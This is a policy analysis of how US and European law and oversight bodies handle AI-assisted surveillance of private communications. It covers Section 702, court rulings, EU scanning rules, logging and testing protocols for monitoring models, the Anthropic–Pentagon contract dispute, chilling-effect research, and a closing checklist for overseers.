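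The Brennan Center also proposes requiring a warrant before agents read an American's messages, so a query that finds nothing would not need one. In another group of 348 FBI queries, which looked only for evidence of crime, agents opened messages after 62. If the same share applied to the 9,100, the court would receive about 1,600 applications a year. That is still more than four times its 2023 total, but Congress could handle the increase by adding judges. Requiring a warrant to read results would also suit searches by description better than requiring one to type a name, if the software can tell which results concern Americans.

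Two witnesses gave Congress opposite advice in January 2026, both relying partly on the same review by the Justice Department's inspector general. Klein (2026), a former chair of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, opposed a court-order requirement, citing the inspector general's finding that the FBI had carried out all the query reforms Congress passed in 2024 and that improper queries had fallen substantially. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, accepted that recorded violations seemed to have fallen, but stressed that the inspector general thought it too soon to declare the problem over, and that nobody had tracked or audited the searches the FBI made using one of its methods.

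The surveillance court's figures give Klein some support. Reviewers found that 171 of 19,364 audited FBI queries, or 0.9 per cent, had broken the standard, although in one field division the share was 11.6 per cent. But the auditors could check only the queries the FBI had recorded, so the figure does not show how staff used the filtering tool. Auditors also assess only whether a search was likely to find foreign intelligence. A judge considering a warrant would usually want evidence about the American concerned, so a low error rate does not show that a judge would have approved the searches.

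### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal, but collection has continued. The law allows it until the court's current certification runs out, and the court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies can therefore keep collecting until about March 2027, and companies must still comply.

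In November the attorney general and the heads of the CIA and of national intelligence asked Congress to renew the law. Supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects that this would avoid the new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner are among those pushing for renewal before the new Congress meets. By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

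Even a permanent end to Section 702 would leave other foreign surveillance in place. Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect communications abroad in bulk without court supervision. Patel notes that under one programme the NSA recorded practically every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Any rule about machine processing that Congress wrote into Section 702 alone would not cover such collection.

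### Minimisation when software listens to everything

In an ordinary criminal wiretap in the United States, federal law requires officers to minimise the interception of conversations outside the scope of the order, which limits what they hear as well as what they keep. In practice, an officer listens to the start of a call and stops listening and recording if, for example, the suspect is talking to his mother about her knee. The officer may check back every minute or so in case the subject has changed.

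Courts apply this rule loosely. In Scott v. United States (1978), agents listened to almost every call on a line, although only about 40 per cent concerned drugs. The Supreme Court found this reasonable, partly because many of the other calls were short or ambiguous. The law also lets officers record first and minimise later when people speak in code or in a foreign language and no suitable interpreter is available.

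Officers on a wiretap can stop listening when a call seems irrelevant, but transcription software has to process the whole call to find out whether any of it is relevant. If officers let the software transcribe everything and then search the text, the rule limiting what they hear protects very little. In the average tap of 2015, 4,968 of the 6,422 communications were not incriminating. An officer listening in person would have heard a minute or two of many calls, but full transcripts would make every word searchable, including what callers said about their health.

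Software could instead improve on the old method. Suppose it transcribes every call, shows officers only the ones it flags and locks the rest away. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, officers would see about 250 of the 4,968 innocent communications, where a listener would have sampled nearly all of them. But nobody would hear the incriminating calls the software missed, or any unflagged call that cleared the suspect. A judge could therefore order the police to keep the unflagged calls under seal for the defence instead of deleting them. The order should state who may unseal them and for what reason, because otherwise they would become an archive for later investigations.

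In foreign intelligence, minimisation begins later, because agencies normally keep what they collect and limit its use afterwards. They generally delete Americans' unreviewed messages after five years and replace Americans' names in reports with labels such as "USP1". Patel argues that language models weaken both protections. Agencies may keep material longer if a senior official certifies that it serves a foreign-intelligence purpose, and a model can draft justifications far faster than an official can check them. If a model drafted 10,000 a day and the official spent ten seconds on each, checking one day's drafts would take about 28 hours. A model that compares several reports might also work out who "USP1" is without anyone filing the formal request that would normally leave a record.

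### How Europe counts the interference

European courts find an interference with privacy earlier in the process. The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. In Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom (2021), a case about bulk interception programmes that Edward Snowden had revealed, the court held that the interference grows over four stages: collecting and briefly storing communications, applying search terms to them, examining the selected items, and keeping or sharing the results. The interference begins at the first stage, though it is not very serious if the agency discards the material immediately. The need for safeguards is greatest at the end, when analysts examine information about a particular person.

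The court did not ban bulk interception, but it found that Britain's system had broken the convention because a government minister, rather than an independent body, authorised the interception, warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to particular people needed no prior internal approval.

The table applies this reasoning to the nightly ranking of people who may be helping smugglers. The court has not ruled on such a system, so the European column is an inference.

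| Step | US surveillance court | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| The agency collects the messages | Reasonable if the approved rules are sound | Interference begins, but is slight |
| Software ranks every sender | Probably processing, so no recorded reason | Interference probably grows |
| An analyst asks for the top 20 | A query, which needs a recorded reason | Interference grows, and search terms need prior control |
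| An analyst reads their messages | Covered by the reason for the query | The most serious interference, with the strongest safeguards |

The European and American approaches are closer in practice than this suggests. The European convention permits an interference if the state can justify it as necessary and proportionate, so a European court can count automatic sorting as a small interference and still allow it. The American court also weighed processing against the government's interest and found it reasonable. But its ruling removed the duty to give a reason each time, and an inspector needs that reason to check a particular decision.

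In La Quadrature du Net (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a French law that let the authorities make telephone and internet companies automatically analyze their users' metadata for signs of terrorism. The software did not identify anyone at first, and the authorities needed further permission to learn a name. The court held that the analysis was itself a serious interference, whatever the authorities did with the results, because it covered everyone who used the service.

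A state may require automated analysis only when it faces a real and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The analysis must be limited to what is strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. The models must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. A person must individually re-examine any match before the authorities take action that harms someone.

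The ruling concerned only metadata, though its reasoning should apply even more strongly to the content of messages. It also covers only monitoring that the state makes companies carry out. If an agency taps a cable itself, EU privacy rules for communications do not apply, but the European Convention on Human Rights still does.

### The EU's rules on scanning messages

The EU's law on provider scanning rests on the same view of machine processing. Its privacy rules forbid companies to intercept or monitor messages without users' consent, with no exception for checks by software. Since December 2020, these rules have covered messaging apps and webmail as well as telephone companies. Companies that had looked for child abuse images for years therefore needed permission to continue, even though no one would review most of the messages they scanned. In 2021 the EU gave them a temporary exception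 for voluntary scanning of images, video and text, but not audio.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company that chooses to scan private communications is generally free to do so. Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but does not require them to look for it. If the law required them to search, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, and the scanning would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

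The European exception lapsed in April 2026, after EU legislators failed to agree on an extension in time. They revived it in July, and it now runs until 2028. It allows companies to scan ordinary email accounts and unencrypted chats, but excludes end-to-end encrypted services.

A permanent law has been under negotiation since the European Commission proposed one in 2022. The original plan would have let authorities order companies to scan messages. La Quadrature du Net was a serious obstacle because the court had accepted automatic analysis of everyone's data only to meet a threat to national security, and child abuse, however grave, is a matter of criminal law. EU governments have since dropped compulsory scanning from their draft. If the negotiators settle on voluntary scanning, companies will again make the first decision about whose messages software examines, and lawmakers will still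 have to show why that is proportionate for people under no suspicion.

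## Authorising, logging and testing the system

Outsiders need some way to control each monitoring system, whether a company scans messages by choice or an agency collects them under a warrant. They can approve the system in advance, read its records, test it, and make its operators remedy any harm it causes. Legislators designed most of these checks when people did the listening, and each check is harder to apply to software.

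### Approving a model instead of a name

An American wiretap order names a person or a line, and a judge can compare it with the evidence. A British bulk interception warrant is broader and lists the purposes for which analysts may select material. After a minister signs the warrant, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. Neither document has an obvious place for describing the monitoring software.

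Suppose a warrant lets an agency search a collection for threats to life. In January the agency uses a classifier with a threshold of 0.8, and staff read 40 conversations a day. By June it has switched to a language model, added a score for anger in the voice and lowered the threshold to 0.6, and staff read 400 a day. The warrant and its purpose are the same, and the judge may learn of these changes only when the warrant comes up for renewal, if at all.

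Officials usually weigh intrusion one investigation at a time, and a shortage of people to listen used to limit the total. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO, 2025), which oversees surveillance by British public authorities, wants to know how AI may increase the number of people whom authorities can investigate, and how it may change the intrusion on the privacy of those people and of bystanders.

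IPCO takes advice from a Technology Advisory Panel chaired by the computer scientist Muffy Calder, who co-wrote a study of the privacy intrusion that automated analysis causes (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023). The panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) lists questions for agencies about four stages: the concept, the development of the model, its operation and the use of its results. At the concept stage, UKAuthority reports, an agency should ask whether AI is necessary and appropriate for the purpose, and should have a policy for retraining and testing. These are good questions, but the panel states that the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, so an agency can ignore it without breaking any rule.

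A better authorisation would specify the collection, the question, the languages, the model version, the threshold and the largest number of people whose messages staff may open. It would also list the changes that need fresh approval. A workable rule is to include any change that affects who gets flagged, such as a new model, prompt, threshold or source of data. Agencies could fairly object that they adjust software every week and would swamp the judges with requests, so a judge could approve some changes in advance, such as any new version that passes the original tests and flags no more than 10 per cent more people.

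### Recording what an AI agent did

American query rules are written for analysts who type a search and record a reason for it. In March 2026 the campaign group Restore the Fourth argued in *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* that an analyst could avoid recording a reason by putting the question to a language model. The paper offers no evidence that agencies do this. But the FBI's filtering tool, which let staff search for Americans without recording reasons, shows how a new interface can let staff avoid an old rule.

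The group wants the law to count it as a query each time a language model takes in an American's communications. That would be hard to apply, because a model that indexes a whole collection would generate millions of queries a night, and the real searches would be hard to find among them. It makes more sense to count what the software opens in response to an instruction.

AI agents make the choice of unit important. Suppose an analyst tells an agent to find out who supplies the cocaine seller. The agent runs searches, reads the results, looks up new people and reports five names.

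| What the log counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Instructions typed | 1 |
| Searches run | 2,300 |
| Messages the agent opened | 9,000 |
| People whose messages it opened | 640 |
| People named to the analyst | 5 |

Every row is accurate, and an agency could report any of them. The four American agencies ran 69,207 queries for Americans in 2023. If analysts had given that work to software agents that ran 100 queries for each instruction, the number of instructions would have been about 700, which would look like a large improvement in privacy. Legislators should ask how many people's messages the software opened and, separately, how many people's messages a person read.

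An informant's tip about the seller, recorded as the reason for the searches, may justify the first one, but it probably doesn't justify the two-thousandth, which might concern a customer's sister. The agency could make the agent ask for a new reason before it opens the messages of a lawyer, a journalist, or anyone more than one step removed from the suspect. A person should write that reason, since a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any search.

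### Could machines be easier to audit than listeners?

There is a good argument that automation makes monitoring easier to oversee. An officer could note when she listened to a call, but nobody could later establish what she heard, what she ignored or whether she kept listening because she knew the caller. Software can record every item it opens, the order it opens them in and which version was running. Auditors could examine 19,364 FBI queries only because a computer had recorded them.

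This argument holds only under conditions that many systems probably don't meet:

- The database itself must write the log entry before it releases a message. If each application keeps its own log, a new tool can bypass the record, as the FBI's filter did.
- Nobody should be able to alter the log unnoticed. One method is to store with each entry an exact hash of the entry before it. If someone changes Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored on Tuesday. The agency can send the latest hash to the overseer every evening, so it cannot quietly rebuild the whole chain.
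- The log must include the prompt, the settings, the retrieved passages and the answer.
- Auditors should rely on the record of what an agent opened. The agent's explanation of why it did so is generated text and can be wrong, like any summary.
- Someone has to read the log. If analysts set agents 500 tasks a day like the one in the table, the log gains more than a million entries daily.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Auditors will need software to pick out odd entries, and that software will also miss some and wrongly flag others. They should also check complete tasks at random. If 1 per cent of tasks are improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If 0.1 per cent are improper, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. The log also needs protection, because it lists the people the agency is interested in and contains extracts from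 their messages.

### Testing before use and after every update

Overseers already know that a good test includes planted messages, samples of unflagged items and separate results for each language. A protocol could combine these as follows.

1. Before testing, the overseer writes down the pass marks, such as a recall of at least 70 per cent in every language and a maximum false-positive rate.
2. People independent of the agency and the vendor write the test messages in each language. They include slang, jokes and innocent messages that resemble guilty ones.
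3. The testers feed the messages in at the start of the system. For calls they use recorded speech over a telephone line, so that transcription errors count.
4. Reviewers do not know which items are planted. Afterwards the agency removes them, so that no invented suspect stays in its files.
5. The overseer reads samples of unflagged items from different parts of the scoring range.
6. After each change to the system, the overseer repeats the test with some of the old messages and some new ones.

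Planting more messages gives a more precise estimate of recall. If the system flags 160 of 200 planted messages, its measured recall is 80 per cent, and its true recall probably lies between 74 and 85 per cent. If it flags 16 of 20, its measured recall is also 80 per cent, but its true recall could easily be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. An agency that plants 200 messages in English and 20 in Somali therefore learns little about the system's recall in Somali.

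Samples of unflagged messages also need care. Suppose 100,000 messages scored below the threshold, 2,000 of them only just below it. The overseer reads 300 of those 2,000 and finds 6 that should have been flagged, which suggests about 40 in the group. She then reads 300 of the other 98,000 and finds none. By the rule of thumb for samples with no errors, that group could still contain up to 980. Most of the uncertainty about missed messages is therefore in the group the software scored as safest, where an agency short of time is least likely to look.

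After an update, running the old and new versions on the same messages and comparing the results message by message is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose the old version flagged 160 of 200 planted messages and the new one flags 150, missing 30 that the old one caught and catching 20 that it missed. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five, so the totals alone are weak evidence that the update made the system worse. But if 25 of the 30 newly missed messages are in Somali, the update has made detection worse in that language, and the agency should not put it into use.

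The agency can also run both versions on a day's real traffic before switching. If the old version flags 1,000 messages and the new one 1,050, and 700 messages are in both sets, reviewers need to read only the 650 on which the versions disagree to see what the update changes. This comparison doesn't reveal messages that both versions miss.

### Telling people, correcting and deleting

In an ordinary American wiretap, the court normally has to notify the people named in the order within 90 days after the tap ends. When an automated system scores someone's messages and dismisses them, that person usually isn't told. People it wrongly flags usually aren't told either, unless their account is closed or the police arrive. Notifying everyone would be impractical for bulk collection and might expose investigations, but notifying people harmed by mistakes is much more feasible.

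British law takes roughly that approach. The commissioner tells people about an error if it was serious and telling them is in the public interest. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* describes 11 investigations into possible serious errors that year. Two met the test, one concerning the seizure of migrants' mobile phones and the other a wrongful arrest. Those numbers are tiny for a system that covers hundreds of public authorities. The authorities may be careful, but an error can be investigated only after someone notices it, and a wrong flag that only moved someone up a list is seldom noticed.

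Complaint systems differ in what they can do for people who don't know whether the state monitored them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts such complaints, but a person who loses normally learns only that the tribunal made no ruling in their favour. In Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found Sweden's signals-intelligence law deficient partly because people who asked for a check could not get a reasoned decision.

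In 2022, the CTIVD, the Dutch review committee for the intelligence services, ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The services had declared whole datasets relevant so they could keep them beyond the legal time limit, although most of the people in them were of no interest. The committee's decision was binding, and Bits of Freedom won even though it could not show which individuals had been harmed.

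Deletion is harder once software has processed a message. Removing the original from the main database can leave all of these behind:

| What remains | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Entries in the keyword index | Remove every entry for the message |
| The embedding | Delete the list of numbers |
| Transcript, translation and summary | Delete them, or produce them again after a correction |
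| Scores and earlier flags | Recalculate the scores of everyone they affected |
| Reports sent to other agencies | Tell the recipients and get confirmation |
| A model trained on the message | Retrain it without the message, or record that it is still there |

John Morris and colleagues at Cornell showed in 2023 that software can often rebuild a short text word for word from its embedding, so embeddings should not be treated as anonymous. Corrections must also reach the records derived from a transcript. If a transcript says "Karen" instead of "Karim", correcting it does not remove a woman named Karen from a list of associates that was already made from it.

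To test deletion, an inspector can plant a message containing an invented name, wait a week, ask the agency to delete it, and then search for it by keyword, by meaning and by questioning the language model. If the name appears in any result, a copy survived. No search tool should be able to access calls kept under seal for the defence.

### Who can do this now

IPCO has unusually good access. According to a government statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), its judicial commissioners and inspectors cover more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence services, and its report for 2024 was positive about how those authorities had used their powers. Its technical capacity is more limited. Computer Weekly asks whether the six experts on its advisory panel are capable of overseeing the agencies. IPCO's inspectors are still gathering information about AI through discussions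 during inspections.

Privacy International argues that the law is the bigger weakness. Its November 2026 report found that British intelligence agencies can be exempted from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. The group wants some uses of AI banned, especially in automated decisions. It has little direct evidence of what the agencies do, but its point about the exemptions rests on published legislation. Anderson (2023), the Act's official reviewer, also thought in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* that new technology, including AI, would probably require a replacement for the Act for the 2030s.

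The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act's high-risk rules on logging, testing and human oversight can apply when a police force uses software to profile suspects, but not when an intelligence agency uses the same product only for national security. The agency's overseer then has to rely on national law. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, an inspector should ask whether anyone has passed the results to the police.

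Dutch oversight bodies have stronger powers. One committee must approve the most intrusive methods in advance, and another, the CTIVD, reviews operations. In 2022 the CTIVD examined tools that automatically search many online sources, including leaked data, and concluded that lawmakers had not foreseen them and that the law provided too few safeguards. Those tools searched mostly open and purchased sources, but the same problem arises when a power written for manual work is used to monitor private messages automatically. Since July 2024, a temporary law has also let the CTIVD make binding decisions during some cyber investigations.

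American oversight is weaker than it looks on paper. The surveillance court reviews the agencies' rules each year, but it relies largely on what the government tells it. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, a list of questions for Congress, asks whether the court has received a comprehensive description of every AI system in the Section 702 programme. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member, two short of the quorum it needs to act. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. It would be unwise to count the board as a safeguard without checking how many members are sitting and what it has published since the removals.

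None of these bodies appears to have published error rates from its own tests of an agency's software. IPCO and the CTIVD are best placed to start doing this, because they can already enter the agencies and see the systems. They would need more engineers and linguists, and a legal right to put test messages into a live system.

### Company terms as a safeguard

With the law unsettled, AI companies have written limits into their contracts. The best-known dispute is between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had used Claude under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, according to the US District Court for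 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. Both sides claimed to oppose mass surveillance, but they disagreed about whether existing law was enough and whether a supplier could add its own restrictions.

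On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military supply chain, eventually under two laws. On 27 August federal judge Rita Lin struck down one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding the Defense Department's decision reasonable, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

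On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The most useful result of the lawsuit for an overseer is the evidence about enforcement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the ban on surveillance was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or switch off a model after delivery. The version for national-security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the company had no access to the scores. It would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. An inspector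 with legal access to the department might be able to obtain the scores, which could be more useful than the contractual ban.

In the same case, the court found that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before use by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Government lawyers nevertheless argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them, Fortune (2026) reported. They were arguing about hidden sabotage, which is very hard to rule out. Testing can measure how often a model flags innocent people even if nobody understands how the model works. But if the department cannot evaluate these models at all, it has no basis for assuring Congress that one will handle Americans' messages properly.

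OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. The contract permits use for all lawful purposes and bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, after criticism, the company announced an addition that forbids the department from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home. As of the next day, the two sides had agreed to the change but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The contract does not cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

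Just Security's questions for Congress include what "unconstrained" and "intentionally" mean. The answers matter because an analyst who searches a foreign-intelligence collection by description may get Americans in the results without aiming at them, and a government lawyer could call that lawful, constrained and unintentional. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's changing statements that week had only raised more questions.

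OpenAI's contract is less clearly worded than Anthropic's but provides better ways to check for misuse. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and employees with security clearances take part, so it should be able to detect some misuse that Anthropic could not. OpenAI also says the contract holds the department to current surveillance law even if the law later changes. The company's main remedy for a breach is to end the contract, which wouldn't help anyone whose messages an analyst had already read.

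Neither contract settles the harder cases. According to news reporting quoted by Restore the Fourth, Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it would let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under foreign-intelligence law. That appears to include Section 702 data, which contains many Americans' messages. A company's definition of mass surveillance may therefore exclude the practice a legislator is worried about.

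The government argues that company limits are undemocratic. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told reporters that it would not let "any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond what Congress had passed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Some people who support Anthropic's restrictions partly agree. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, condemns the blacklisting but argues that unelected executives should not decide such questions. Gantt adds that a new chief executive could quietly change the terms, and that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress to pass real ones.

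Michael and Gantt are right about who should decide, but their argument depends on elected authorities having made adequate law. MLex (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology told the appeals court that US law does not adequately protect Americans from this kind of surveillance. Congress has not settled how far agencies may buy personal data or let software rank everyone in a collection. Until it does, "all lawful uses" permits much that voters may never have considered.

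Company terms are still a weak substitute, partly because the buyer can go elsewhere. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Anthropic's refusal was more useful as a warning, because it started a public argument about uses that would otherwise have stayed in a confidential contract.

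### What people stop saying

Logs and tests cover only messages that people sent, so they cannot measure the harm when someone decides not to send one. Most of the evidence for this self-censorship dates from after June 2013, when the Snowden files made American surveillance front-page news.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used an interrupted time series, which compares a trend before and after a sudden event. Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from early 2012 to mid-2014. Views fell by about a fifth after the revelations, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Readers may have lost interest for other reasons, but the less sensitive articles Penney used for comparison did not show the same change.

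Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google search data for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how embarrassing each term was and how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After June 2013, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble fell compared with the others. This is stronger evidence than a simple drop in traffic, because a general change in internet habits should have affected all kinds of terms. But both studies used totals, so neither can show who stopped searching or why.

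In an experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested the effect of reminding some of them, chosen at random, that the government could monitor what they did online. All of them then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and reported whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought most others disagreed with them, especially if they considered surveillance justified. The study measured intentions on a single topic, and people may behave differently on their own accounts.

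Surveys give larger figures but are weaker evidence. In late 2013 the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed roughly 520 American writers on how they had reacted to the news, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular subject. Writers who were worried about surveillance may have been more likely to answer.

These studies suggest that some people probably avoid lawful subjects when they believe the government is watching. However, the studies are old, and none tested reactions to software that analyses and scores whole conversations. The effect could be stronger now, or people may have grown used to being monitored. A prison system that introduces AI monitoring in stages could test this by comparing the number and length of calls in prisons that already have it with those in prisons that don't yet. Inspectors could ask for that comparison before the last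 prison adopts the system.

### A checklist for overseers

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| What is the system allowed to look for, and in whose communications? | "Anything relevant to security" |
| Which model, prompt and threshold are in use today? | Only the vendor knows |
| Which changes need new approval? | None, because the purpose is the same |
| How many people's messages did the software open last month, and how many did staff read? | A number of queries |
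| Does every route to the data create a log entry? | Yes, except filters and exports |
| Can staff reconstruct this flag from the original message? | They kept only the score |
| What are the precision and recall on real traffic at this threshold? | The vendor's accuracy figure |
| What are they for each language and dialect? | An overall average |
| Who reads items that the software did not flag? | Nobody |
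| What share of flags do reviewers reject? | Almost none, although the thing sought is rare |
| What does the reviewer see or hear? | A summary or a score |
| What event does the risk score predict, and by when? | "Risk" |
| Who tells someone harmed by a wrong flag? | The person has to ask |
| Can the agency delete this planted message now and prove it? | It is gone from the main database |
| Which limits exist only in a supplier's contract? | The limits on domestic surveillance |
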